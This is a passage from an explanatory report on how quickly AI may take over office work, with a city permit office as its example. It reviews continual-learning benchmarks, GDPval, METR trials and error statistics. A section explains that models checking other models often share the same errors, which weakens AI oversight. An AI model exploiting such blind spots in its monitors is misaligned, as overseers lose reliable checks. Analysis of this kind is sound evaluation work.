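In the same comments, Greenblatt also objected that most useful tasks were limited by something other than learning, such as confusion, and that ordinary retraining would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems if a company had offered it as an easy product. Greenblatt saw no difference in kind between a person noticing that something went badly and a model adjusting its weights after a failure. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but were improving at both.

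Events since then have partly supported Greenblatt. Between April 2025 and November 2026, time horizons grew from under two hours to about a working week without any general solution to continual learning, so for many tasks the obstacle was evidently something else. But METR's tests assume no background knowledge, so they largely leave out the experience that Patel had in mind.

Patel's premise has also held up, since tests published in 2026 show that AI agents still gain little from experience. Patel's conclusion about offices is harder to check. AI companies' revenue shows that customers have found many uses for models that don't learn, yet AI still helped with only about 6% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Patel's argument is consistent with both facts. But if the inability to learn were the only obstacle, it should hold back employers with access to the same models about equally, and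 the contrast between American and Danish hiring suggests that it doesn't. Patel's estimate of less than a quarter of employment can't be tested, because it assumed that AI progress would stop and progress continued.

If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, Kokotajlo's mechanism has begun to operate. The date looks less likely to hold, because progress has been slower than *AI 2027* forecast. The scenario's version of weekly retraining isn't due until 2027, and neither writer's date for full learning on the job has arrived.

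### How Continual Learning Bench measures learning

A system might score well on a series of tasks because it learned along the way, or because it was already strong enough to do each task as well from a fresh start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues published *Continual Learning Bench* in June 2026 to distinguish the two. Each of its six domains is a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. A system can discover this structure by working through the problems but could not have known it from its training.

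| Domain | Work | What experience can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fix 19 bugs in two open-source projects | Where the important code and tests are |
| Databases | Answer 40 questions about product reviews | What the obscure table and column names mean |
| Radio monitoring | Report the occupied channels after each of 90 scans | Which silent channels will be used again |
| Epidemiology | Estimate survival for 36 patient groups from five biased studies | Which traits matter across all the studies |
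| Sales | Forecast furniture sales in three cities while seeing one shop's data at a time | How fast demand grows for each kind of product |
| Poker | Play 120 hands against three types of opponent | How each opponent bets |

In the database domain, the system may run up to 15 trial searches before it answers a question, and a correct answer scores higher if the system used fewer searches. It might learn that one product group stores prices in cents and another in dollars, and then skip the searches it needed to find that out. Halfway through, somebody reorganises the database, which makes some of what the system has learned false. This kind of change is called drift, and it also happens in other domains. In poker, for example, the opponent changes style several times.

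Each system goes through the problems once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every problem. The gain is the reward with experience minus the reward without it. To compare domains, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the largest one possible:

normalised gain = (*r*<sub>with</sub> − *r*<sub>without</sub>) / (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>without</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>with</sub> and *r*<sub>without</sub> are the average rewards with and without experience, and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible average. On the 40 database questions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.1 points with experience and 8.2 without. The gain was 13.9 out of a possible 31.8, or 44%.

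That was one of the better results. Averaged over all six domains, the best system captured about 25% of its available gain.

| How the system keeps experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
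| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Leaving the whole history in the context worked better than most systems built to manage memory. The exception was Mem0, which gained as much as plain context with the same model, though its total reward was lower. The evidence against notepads and playbooks is stronger. Keeping a notepad made Sonnet 4.6 worse at poker. It won about 317 big blinds (the game's basic stake) when it started every hand afresh, but only 115 with the notepad.

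Some failures came from trusting the latest result too much. In the sales domain, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast five years of flat sales. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated demand for the same product and forecast growth of 16% a year. Other agents failed to use what they had seen. One had come across relevant patient traits in earlier studies, but gave the same survival figures for 28 different groups when a later study did not record those traits. No system learned much about epidemiology.

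The 25% figure somewhat understates how well the systems learned, because even an ideal learner would score below 100%. A perfect score on the database questions requires answering every question correctly without a trial search, including the first, before the system has seen the database. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined ideal learning for many of the tasks. They also tested no method that updates weights, so the benchmark can't be used to compare retraining with notes.

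### Other tests and newer models

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, looks more like office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 occupational roles. Each task has five levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a chip design, then diagnoses a fault, repairs it, checks the security of the result and writes a notice to customers. To reach the next level, an agent has to meet every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, with one chance to revise each failed submission.

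These numbers are weak evidence about learning. An agent that passed each level it reached 75% of the time, and never learned or forgot anything, would clear 46% of the levels and finish 24% of the tasks, almost exactly what Opus 5 did. An agent that learned could get the same result if the later levels were harder. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that isolating the value of retained knowledge would take a second run with the agent's memory reset before each task. For now, the results are better evidence that most agents still fail at long chains of dependent work.

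*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without experience. In one part, an agent solves mysteries by asking up to 20 questions, and a grader scores its explanation out of 100. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus model scored 24 on a new mystery without experience and 37 after six earlier mysteries. The other four models' scores changed by between −4 and +6 points, which could be chance.

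In another part of the test, models saw one solved problem and then had to solve a similar one. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when the example included an explanation and program code, but 6% when it gave only the right answer. Part of the difference arises simply because a model can reuse the code it was given. Still, an archive of bare approvals and refusals would probably teach a system far less than one that records how officials reached their decisions. The permit office has an advantage because its officials must explain their decisions in letters, provided the letters give the real reasons.

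These results don't show whether newer models learn better. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, compared older and newer AI models in November 2026. Five agents built prediction models for a series of related problems, with half an hour for each problem. All five found good solutions sooner when they kept their files and history than when they started fresh. Agents that kept them were ahead by an average of 24 points out of 100 a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the end.

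| Model | Final score from a fresh start | Change with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 |

Only Sonnet 4.6 clearly achieved better final results with experience, and its score of 77.9 was still below what the newer Opus 5 achieved without any. On this kind of work, switching to a newer model helped more than letting the old one learn. The stronger models may have had less room to improve. They also already know a lot about building prediction models, but general knowledge doesn't include local facts such as which side of a street floods.

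Agents sometimes did worse because they applied old lessons to problems the lessons didn't fit. Qin and colleagues also gave some agents notes from earlier tasks and others notes from unrelated tasks. Both kinds of notes improved the final results of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about the same amount, so the relevance of the lessons made little difference. In these tests, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did not turn experience into better final results, even though they are more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. However, most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and none of the tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the evidence can't show what the latest models do.

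### A narrow success at Bosch

Continual learning already works well on some narrow problems. Bosch wants to predict when its machines will need maintenance, but it keeps introducing new product configurations while the old ones remain in production. A model trained only on the newest data becomes less accurate on the earlier configurations, and the machines produce too much sensor data for Bosch to store it all and retrain from scratch.

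Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning methods on five years of Bosch data from 25 configurations. These methods predicted better than the alternatives, including ordinary retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration, and their cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower.

The problem is much easier than learning an official's job because the question stays the same for every configuration and the company's records eventually show whether a prediction was right. Predicting which applications to the permit office are incomplete is the same kind of problem, so a learning system could take over that task without any new advance. Cases like the protected house beside the stream are different because each one raises new questions, and the office may never find out whether it decided correctly.

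### Two futures with a gap between them

For complex tasks like that one, uncertainty about continual learning widens the forecast in both directions. If AI could learn from officials' corrections as a new colleague does, nobody would have to write down every local rule or build special training data for each city, and the work could change within a few years. If it can't, the office will have to standardise its files, spell out unwritten rules and test the system on one type of case after another. That could take much longer than people would expect from rising test scores.

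Suppose AI that learns on the job is as likely to arrive as not. If it arrives, the task changes at some point in years 2 to 4. If it doesn't, the task changes in years 8 to 14. Every date within each period is equally likely. The average date is then year 7, and the median could be anywhere from year 4 to year 8, but the task doesn't change between those years in either case. An office that prepares for year 7 will be three to five years late if the advance comes and one to seven years early if it doesn't.

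Small disagreements about the odds can also look like large disagreements about dates.

| Chance that the advance comes | Median date | Average date |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Year 3.7 | Year 6.2 |
| 50% | Anywhere from year 4 to year 8 | Year 7 |
| 40% | Year 9 | Year 7.8 |

Two advisers who put the chance at 60% and 40% agree about almost everything, but their median dates are more than five years apart. If they give the mayor only their median dates, "year 4" and "year 9", they will seem to hold opposite views of AI.

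The forecast also moves later as time passes without change. After three years, the chance that the office is in the fast case has dropped from one in two to one in three. After four years, it is zero, and the average date has moved from year 7 to year 11, so the office still expects to wait seven more years, the same as at the start.

Having only two cases is a simplification. An advance could arrive at any point over many years, and partial learning or stronger models could change the task at a date between the two cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of these changes the task in years 4 to 8, and the two original cases share the rest equally. The median is then year 6, which is still in the period when change is least likely. The chance of change is 5% a year in that period, compared with 20% a year in years 2 to 4 and about 7% a year in years 8 to 14.

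Patel expects companies to release a flawed early version of continual learning well before one that learns as people do. If so, an office would get some warning of which case it is in, though the accelerated research Kokotajlo describes would shorten that warning.

### How the work would change

If AI does learn on the job, trials will be less informative than they are now. A trial of a frozen system shows roughly how well it will do similar work next month, but if the system keeps learning, the result is only its starting point. An office that rejects a learning system with a 70% success rate might have had a 90% rate a year later.

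A supplier could also pool what all its copies learn, which Patel points out people cannot do. Suppose one application in 2,000 is of a rare kind. The permit office, with 4,000 applications a year, gets two of these, so if it has ten officials, each will handle one about every five years. The system of a supplier that serves 100 such cities would handle 200 a year, and could soon have more experience of them than any official gets in a career. Patel thinks that pooling across all jobs might produce a superintelligence quite quickly, even without better algorithms. Greenblatt replied that it might take longer if learning needs a lot of computing power.

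Pooling what the AI learns in different cities has drawbacks. Wrong lessons spread as easily as right ones, and a rule that holds in one city may be false in another. Applicants may also object if their files train a system for other cities. If a supplier keeps each customer's lessons separate, cities that start early gain a lead that later ones can't buy. If it pools them, latecomers receive a system that the early cities have trained and that reflects those cities' habits. An office can't tell whether starting early is worthwhile until it knows which arrangement its contract provides.

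A system that learns on the job also soon differs from the one the council approved. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examined this with software that plans a car's path. Researchers updated the software on one group of traffic situations and retested it on others. On average, an update changed the result, from success to failure or the reverse, in 26 to 29% of the other situations. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points.

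The same could happen with permits. Suppose the council approved a system because it matched the officials on 180 of 200 test files. An update then corrects ten of its errors and introduces ten new ones. The score is still 90%, so anyone who checks only the score will miss that 20 files now get a different decision. An applicant whom the system refused in May might have received a permit by applying in June.

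Approval would therefore have to cover how the system changes as well as its first version. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) proposes a procedure for a forecasting system that follows written guidance. When new results arrive, the operator measures how well the current guidance performed, lets the system revise it at most four times, and releases the new version only if it beats the old one on held-back test data. In one trial, this corrected forecasts of internet search trends that had failed when the underlying pattern changed. Forecasts in some other areas became slightly worse, and using the new guidance only for search trends gave the best results. A reviewer could see which rules the system had deleted, which nobody can do when a system learns by changing its weights.

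Such a procedure depends on finding out quickly which answers were right. Search figures arrive on a regular schedule, but an appeal against a building permit can take more than a year, and by then the system may have changed many times.

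## Why does a high test score not show that AI can do the job?

Slow feedback makes an AI system hard to test as well as to train. Researchers want to rerun a benchmark on every new model, which requires problems that a program or a grader can score quickly and cheaply. They therefore tend to choose problems with a clear goal, all the necessary information given at the start and a single result to grade.

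The 200 closed permit files in the supplier's test are complete because officials spent weeks getting missing pages from architects, and the fire service's answer is already in the folder. The supplier counts a decision as right if it matches the official's, because it could take ten years to find out whether, for example, a cellar floods. The score also leaves out the time an official would need to check each decision. A system could match the officials on 90% of these files and still be unable to take a new application all the way to an issued permit.

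### How GDPval compares AI with experts

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to get much closer to real work. They chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and supplied the spreadsheets, drawings or recordings needed to do them. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked work by AI and by people without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour, and two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

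The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. About three months later OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and reported 70.9%, but the effect on the economy remained small.

The time needed for checking explains part of this. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long an expert would take to get a model's work, check it and redo the task if the work was not good enough. Doing the task took an average of 404 minutes and checking took 109. By the same calculation as for the permit office, a model therefore saves time only if more than about 27% of its work is good enough.

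| Model | Expert preferred its work | Speed compared with an expert, no checking | Speed with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but an expert using it would have been only 12% faster. If each check took 109 minutes, even a model whose work was always good enough would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast.

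The calculation somewhat understates how useful the models are, because it assumes that the expert discards all output that is worse than human work. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing entries, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If an expert had to redo only that share of the losing work, GPT-5 would make the expert about 2.2 times as fast. Neither estimate accounts for the damage a catastrophic mistake could do, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic".

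GDPval also gives models more detailed instructions than most bosses give their staff. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The benchmark also excludes tasks that need personal data, a company's own software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. Nearly every file in the permit office would require at least one of these.

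Better scores are still some evidence of demand. Newsroom America summarises research by OpenAI that links gains on benchmarks to faster growth in business use. Weekly requests per active business user to OpenAI's most advanced models rose 3.5 times between April and November 2026. But more requests don't show that a company has changed who does the work.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

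Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a simpler test. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher picked three tasks from their own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI agent to do each one. The researcher then forecast when AI's output on each task would be good enough to use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
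|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong results and missing parts | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many errors that rewriting was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes made up | 10% | Mid-2028 |

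The website looked good at first sight. Its graphs moved when the user changed a setting, but many of its economic predictions were far from the original model's. An automatic test that checked only whether the page worked would have passed it.

For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write up the survey of 421 forecasters' predictions for 2025. The model explained why the forecasters had underestimated AI in cybersecurity, but the researcher could find no justification for this explanation. After about forty comments over two rounds, the model had fixed some faults but left or introduced others.

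Publishing the article was the easiest task for a person, taking about two hours, and the one AI did worst. Claude couldn't reliably copy the text from one browser window to another. ChatGPT Atlas managed this, but at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its invented footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers.

This is one person's judgment of three tasks, and someone more skilled at using agents might have got better results. But it covers things that GDPval leaves out, such as awkward software and an editor's preferences, and any professional could repeat it in an afternoon.

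Some of the forecasts already look too cautious. The researcher expected AI to manage software tasks about a day long by the end of 2026, and thought a person would need several days to rebuild the website. By November METR was measuring a time horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. The 10% forecast for the website therefore looks low, though only a rerun with a current model would settle it. The forecast for the publishing task is less clearly too cautious. The researcher cites a METR finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI has to work by looking at a screen. If that still holds, a 40-hour horizon for software corresponds to between 24 minutes and an hour of on-screen work, and the publishing task takes two hours. For writing, the researcher had no trend to extend and relied on intuition.

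### What happens to the rest of the job

The researcher did not expect to lose the job when AI could do all three tasks. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the bottleneck (the part of the work that limits the result) would move to the follow-up questions, which the host has to think of during the conversation. People often don't notice the next bottleneck until they reach it, so those who treat a job as one task tend to forecast its automation too early.

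A permit office with ten officials and 4,000 applications a year spends about four hours of staff time on each application. Suppose AI takes over checking for missing pages and writing the reasons, which together take two of those hours. The officials still spend two hours on each application, so they can decide at most twice as many, however fast the AI is. If the fire service takes three weeks to reply, applicants still wait at least three weeks.

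AI companies see something similar in their own research. According to METR, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model led staff to add eight times as many lines of code to its programs, while a staff survey suggested that they were about four times as productive. METR later estimated that the company's actual progress had sped up by a factor of about two. The three figures have different dates and methods, but a gain in one step could easily shrink like this before it reaches the final result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its counts of code and experiments. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

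A shifting bottleneck doesn't always protect jobs, though. A research institute can nearly always find more questions worth studying, but the permit office gets 4,000 applications no matter how quickly it decides them. If AI halves the work, the city needs only five of its ten officials for the old tasks, and the other five keep their jobs only if the council wants other work from them, such as more site inspections. The remaining work may also need different skills. And because the argument concerns whole jobs, it is no reason to expect that AI will be slow to take over a particular task, such as writing the reasons for a decision.

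### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

A benchmark measures what AI does alone, but most organisations will first use it alongside their staff. METR tested this kind of use in a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 repairs and improvements that their projects needed, each taking about two hours on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

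The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve more than 60% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs. The benchmark counts a repair as correct if it passes automatic tests, but these developers also had to meet their projects' unwritten standards. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting the rest. They also knew their code so well that they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about beginners, but the developers' mistaken beliefs show that an employer can be misled by asking staff whether an AI tool saves time.

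METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a larger second trial, with about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks at that point. The first trial had found that AI slowed developers down, but in the second, returning developers needed an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up, probably by more than the raw figures suggest.

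The raw figures are too low because some developers kept tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had done this. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut four of them to 15 minutes each and leave the other six unchanged. AI would then save 30% of the developer's time. If the developer holds back two of the four, the measured saving falls to 19%, and if they hold back all four, it falls to zero.

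*Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes avoiding this problem by comparing people who use the current generation of AI with people who use the next one, so that nobody has to work without AI. Such a trial could show whether an upgrade helps, but not how much AI helps overall. To measure that, an organisation has to start early, while its staff are still willing to work without AI.

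### Tests of judgment and of code people would accept

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar divide in what agents could do inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security holes, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at work that required strategic judgment.

In November Kinniment and colleagues added tasks of this second kind to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR also described newer models such as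 Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be one its researchers would want to use.

A more practical standard for software is whether the people who maintain a project would merge a change (add it to their program). In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review repairs that were written by AI models released up to 2025 and had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

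METR later tested newer agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, and METR judged about 70% of the best models' contributions good enough to merge by the maintainer's standards. The agents did better than people only on small budgets. People became better value once spending reached a level between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. A short, cheap trial can therefore make an agent look better than it would on a long project.

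The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, that grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the second version, from October 2026, in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the previous version among its retired tests.

Other demanding tests of professional work give very different scores. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include one for agents that use real office software. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) cover eleven fields where they expect AI to earn the most money. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI has also measured how its agents do on its own researchers' work.

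| Test | What AI has to do | Top score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Tasks of several hours in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a maintainer would merge | 49.1% |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks | Tasks of two to four hours, without human help | 46% |
| GDPx | Very hard tasks in fields such as chip design and finance | 12% |

The models behind these scores are only months apart, so most of the spread comes from how hard the designers made the tests. The scores don't show how far AI is from doing useful work in finance (12%) or what share of a lawyer's job it can do (75.5%). Results also vary within one workplace. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs its models. The permit office can learn even less from GDPx, because its designers deliberately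 left out government, property and insurance.

### Is the gap only temporary?

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check and is improving quickly there too, but that people mistake being worse for not improving. In Todd's view, developers can use the same training methods on such work, though they need longer to find out whether an answer was good, and skills that AI learns on easily checked tasks carry over to others. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but expects AI to become superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks if present trends continue for four more years.

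Several results suggest that the limits found in tests of AI can shift within about a year. Models reached parity with experts on GDPval within months, designs for new tests went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in a year, and the slowdown among developers seems to have turned into a speed-up in about the same time.

This evidence is limited, though, because researchers can only show that AI is improving at a task if they can score it. The hard-to-check tasks with a known trend are therefore the ones for which somebody found a workable check. One of Todd's examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy and related fields. Progress on it is informative, but nobody has a thousand graded decisions on protected houses like the one beside the stream.

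Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google gives a rough idea of the delay. For the same models and an 80% success rate, benchmark scores implied time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months if time horizons double every 3.6 months and almost three years if they double every seven months. This is close to Todd's figure of a couple of years, although Naam presents the comparison as evidence against forecasts of rapid progress.

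They disagree more about whether the gap will close. If real work follows the benchmarks with a constant delay, a planner can take the date from a benchmark trend and add about two years. Naam found that the gap was growing. OpenAI's horizon on its own tasks rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, no fixed delay will be enough. But this evidence covers four months at one company, and a single new model could reverse the finding.

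More realistic tests should narrow the gap between scores and usefulness, but they will cost more to run because graders have to do more of a supervisor's work. The permit office could run a small test itself by giving each new model the same twenty applications as they first arrived, with pages missing and the fire service not yet consulted. It could then time how long its officials need to turn the results into decisions they would sign.

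## Why are failures in use hard to predict?

A trial on twenty applications can show the permit office roughly how much time AI would save, but not how often it would make a serious mistake, such as approving a staircase that cannot serve as a fire escape. If the system makes such a mistake in one decision out of 200, the office has a 90% chance of seeing none in the trial. But the system would make about 20 such mistakes a year if it decided all 4,000 applications.

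"Failure" can also mean that an organisation abandons an AI project or reverses it, for example by rehiring people it had let go. Errors and reversals don't always occur together. An office may keep a mediocre system for years because its old software was worse, and a council may cancel a reliable one because the supplier doubles the price. To predict a reversal, a planner needs the same data about the system as for predicting errors, and also needs to know what managers measured before they committed to it and how much trouble staff and customers will accept.

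### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose that every decision has the same chance *q* of a serious error, and that one error doesn't change the chance of another. The chance of *n* decisions in a row without a serious error is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1%, a run of 300 decisions will be clean about 5% of the time. An office that has seen 300 clean decisions can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. It can't rule out a rate just below that, which would mean almost 40 serious errors a year. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after a clean run is three divided by the number of decisions.

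To show that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000, the office needs about 30,000 trials without one, which is seven and a half years of applications. If one serious error occurs, it needs about 47,000 trials to support the same conclusion. Most offices also don't know how often their own officials make such errors, so they can't easily tell whether the system is worse.

Small error rates also add up when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its errors, it completes the whole task without an error only 37% of the time. The last column of this table shows what happens if a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and somebody corrects them.

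| Success per step | 100 steps, no correction | 100 steps, nine errors in ten corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 82% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

If an office knows only that each step succeeds between 98% and 99.5% of the time, it can't tell whether a process with no error correction would succeed 13% or 61% of the time. Good checks narrow the range to between 82% and 95%, so the quality of the checking can matter more than the quality of the model.

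An agent can also recover by starting again. One that succeeds 37% of the time has about a 75% chance of at least one success in three attempts. But somebody has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and the failed ones must do no lasting harm. An agent that has sent a refusal to the wrong applicant can't undo it by starting over. Recovery is therefore easier in software, where automatic tests reveal many faults within minutes, than in a permit office.

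To finish 99% of 100-step processes without correction, an agent would have to get 99.99% of steps right. Showing that it does takes 30,000 steps without an error, or 300 error-free runs of the whole process.

### Errors that come in groups

All these figures assume that errors are independent, and for AI they often aren't. Every copy of a model is likely to misread the building code in the same way, while ten officials would make different mistakes. If the system misunderstands the rule on basement flats, which affects 2% of applications, it will make 80 wrong decisions a year in this office, or 8,000 in total if the supplier serves 100 such cities.

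Grouped errors also make a test less informative than it looks. If 300 test files cover 30 kinds of case, and the system gets each kind either always right or always wrong, the office has in effect run only 30 trials. Even if the system makes no errors in the test, its true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

A second model from another company may miss the first model's mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but so did pairs of accurate models from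 different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any group of forecasters, human or machine, gets unexpected events wrong.

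If the permit office's first model decides 5% of applications wrongly, it makes 200 errors a year. A second model checking those decisions would miss ten of the errors if it was also wrong 5% of the time but independently, and 100 if it shared half of the first model's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that choosing a model from a different company or with a different design is weak evidence that the two will fail independently. It argues that auditors should compare how the models behave and test that comparison against actual failures. The office could do this with old files, by counting how many of the first model's mistakes the second one catches.

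Shared judgments can also harm people even when no single decision looks wrong. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable rather than wrongly rejected.

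### Chatbots and voting questions

An error-free test guarantees little about how a chatbot will perform once conditions change. For *AI and Elections* (2026), the American pro-democracy group States United twice tested how ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries answer voters' questions. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the group found no errors in 402 responses.

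By the rule of thumb, 402 clean trials would put the error rate below about 0.75%. But the responses came from a fixed set of questions about three states, so they were far from 402 independent trials. Google also changed its search results during the study, so a customer who had approved them in January would have had a different product in February. From about 2 February, Google often replaced its written summaries of election topics with a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contain no statement that could be wrong. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's summaries mentioned the state's official election website, but none of the lists did.

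A test in June 2026 gave much worse results. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions about each of ten states. They judged 29% of the English answers incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. About 12% were outdated or inaccurate, which could seriously mislead a voter. For example, Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

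| Model | Accurate and complete answers in English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
| Muse Spark | 61% |

The two studies don't contradict each other. The June test included four weaker models, used a stricter standard of completeness and covered states picked partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. It also ran each question only once and accessed five of the models through a developer interface, so the small differences among the bottom four mean little. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, a drop that an office testing only in English would have missed.

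The same models did well on questions that sound more dangerous. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false claims about election fraud, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. Developers have probably prepared their models more thoroughly for well-known false claims than for questions about a new deadline in Utah.

### When people or models behave differently in use

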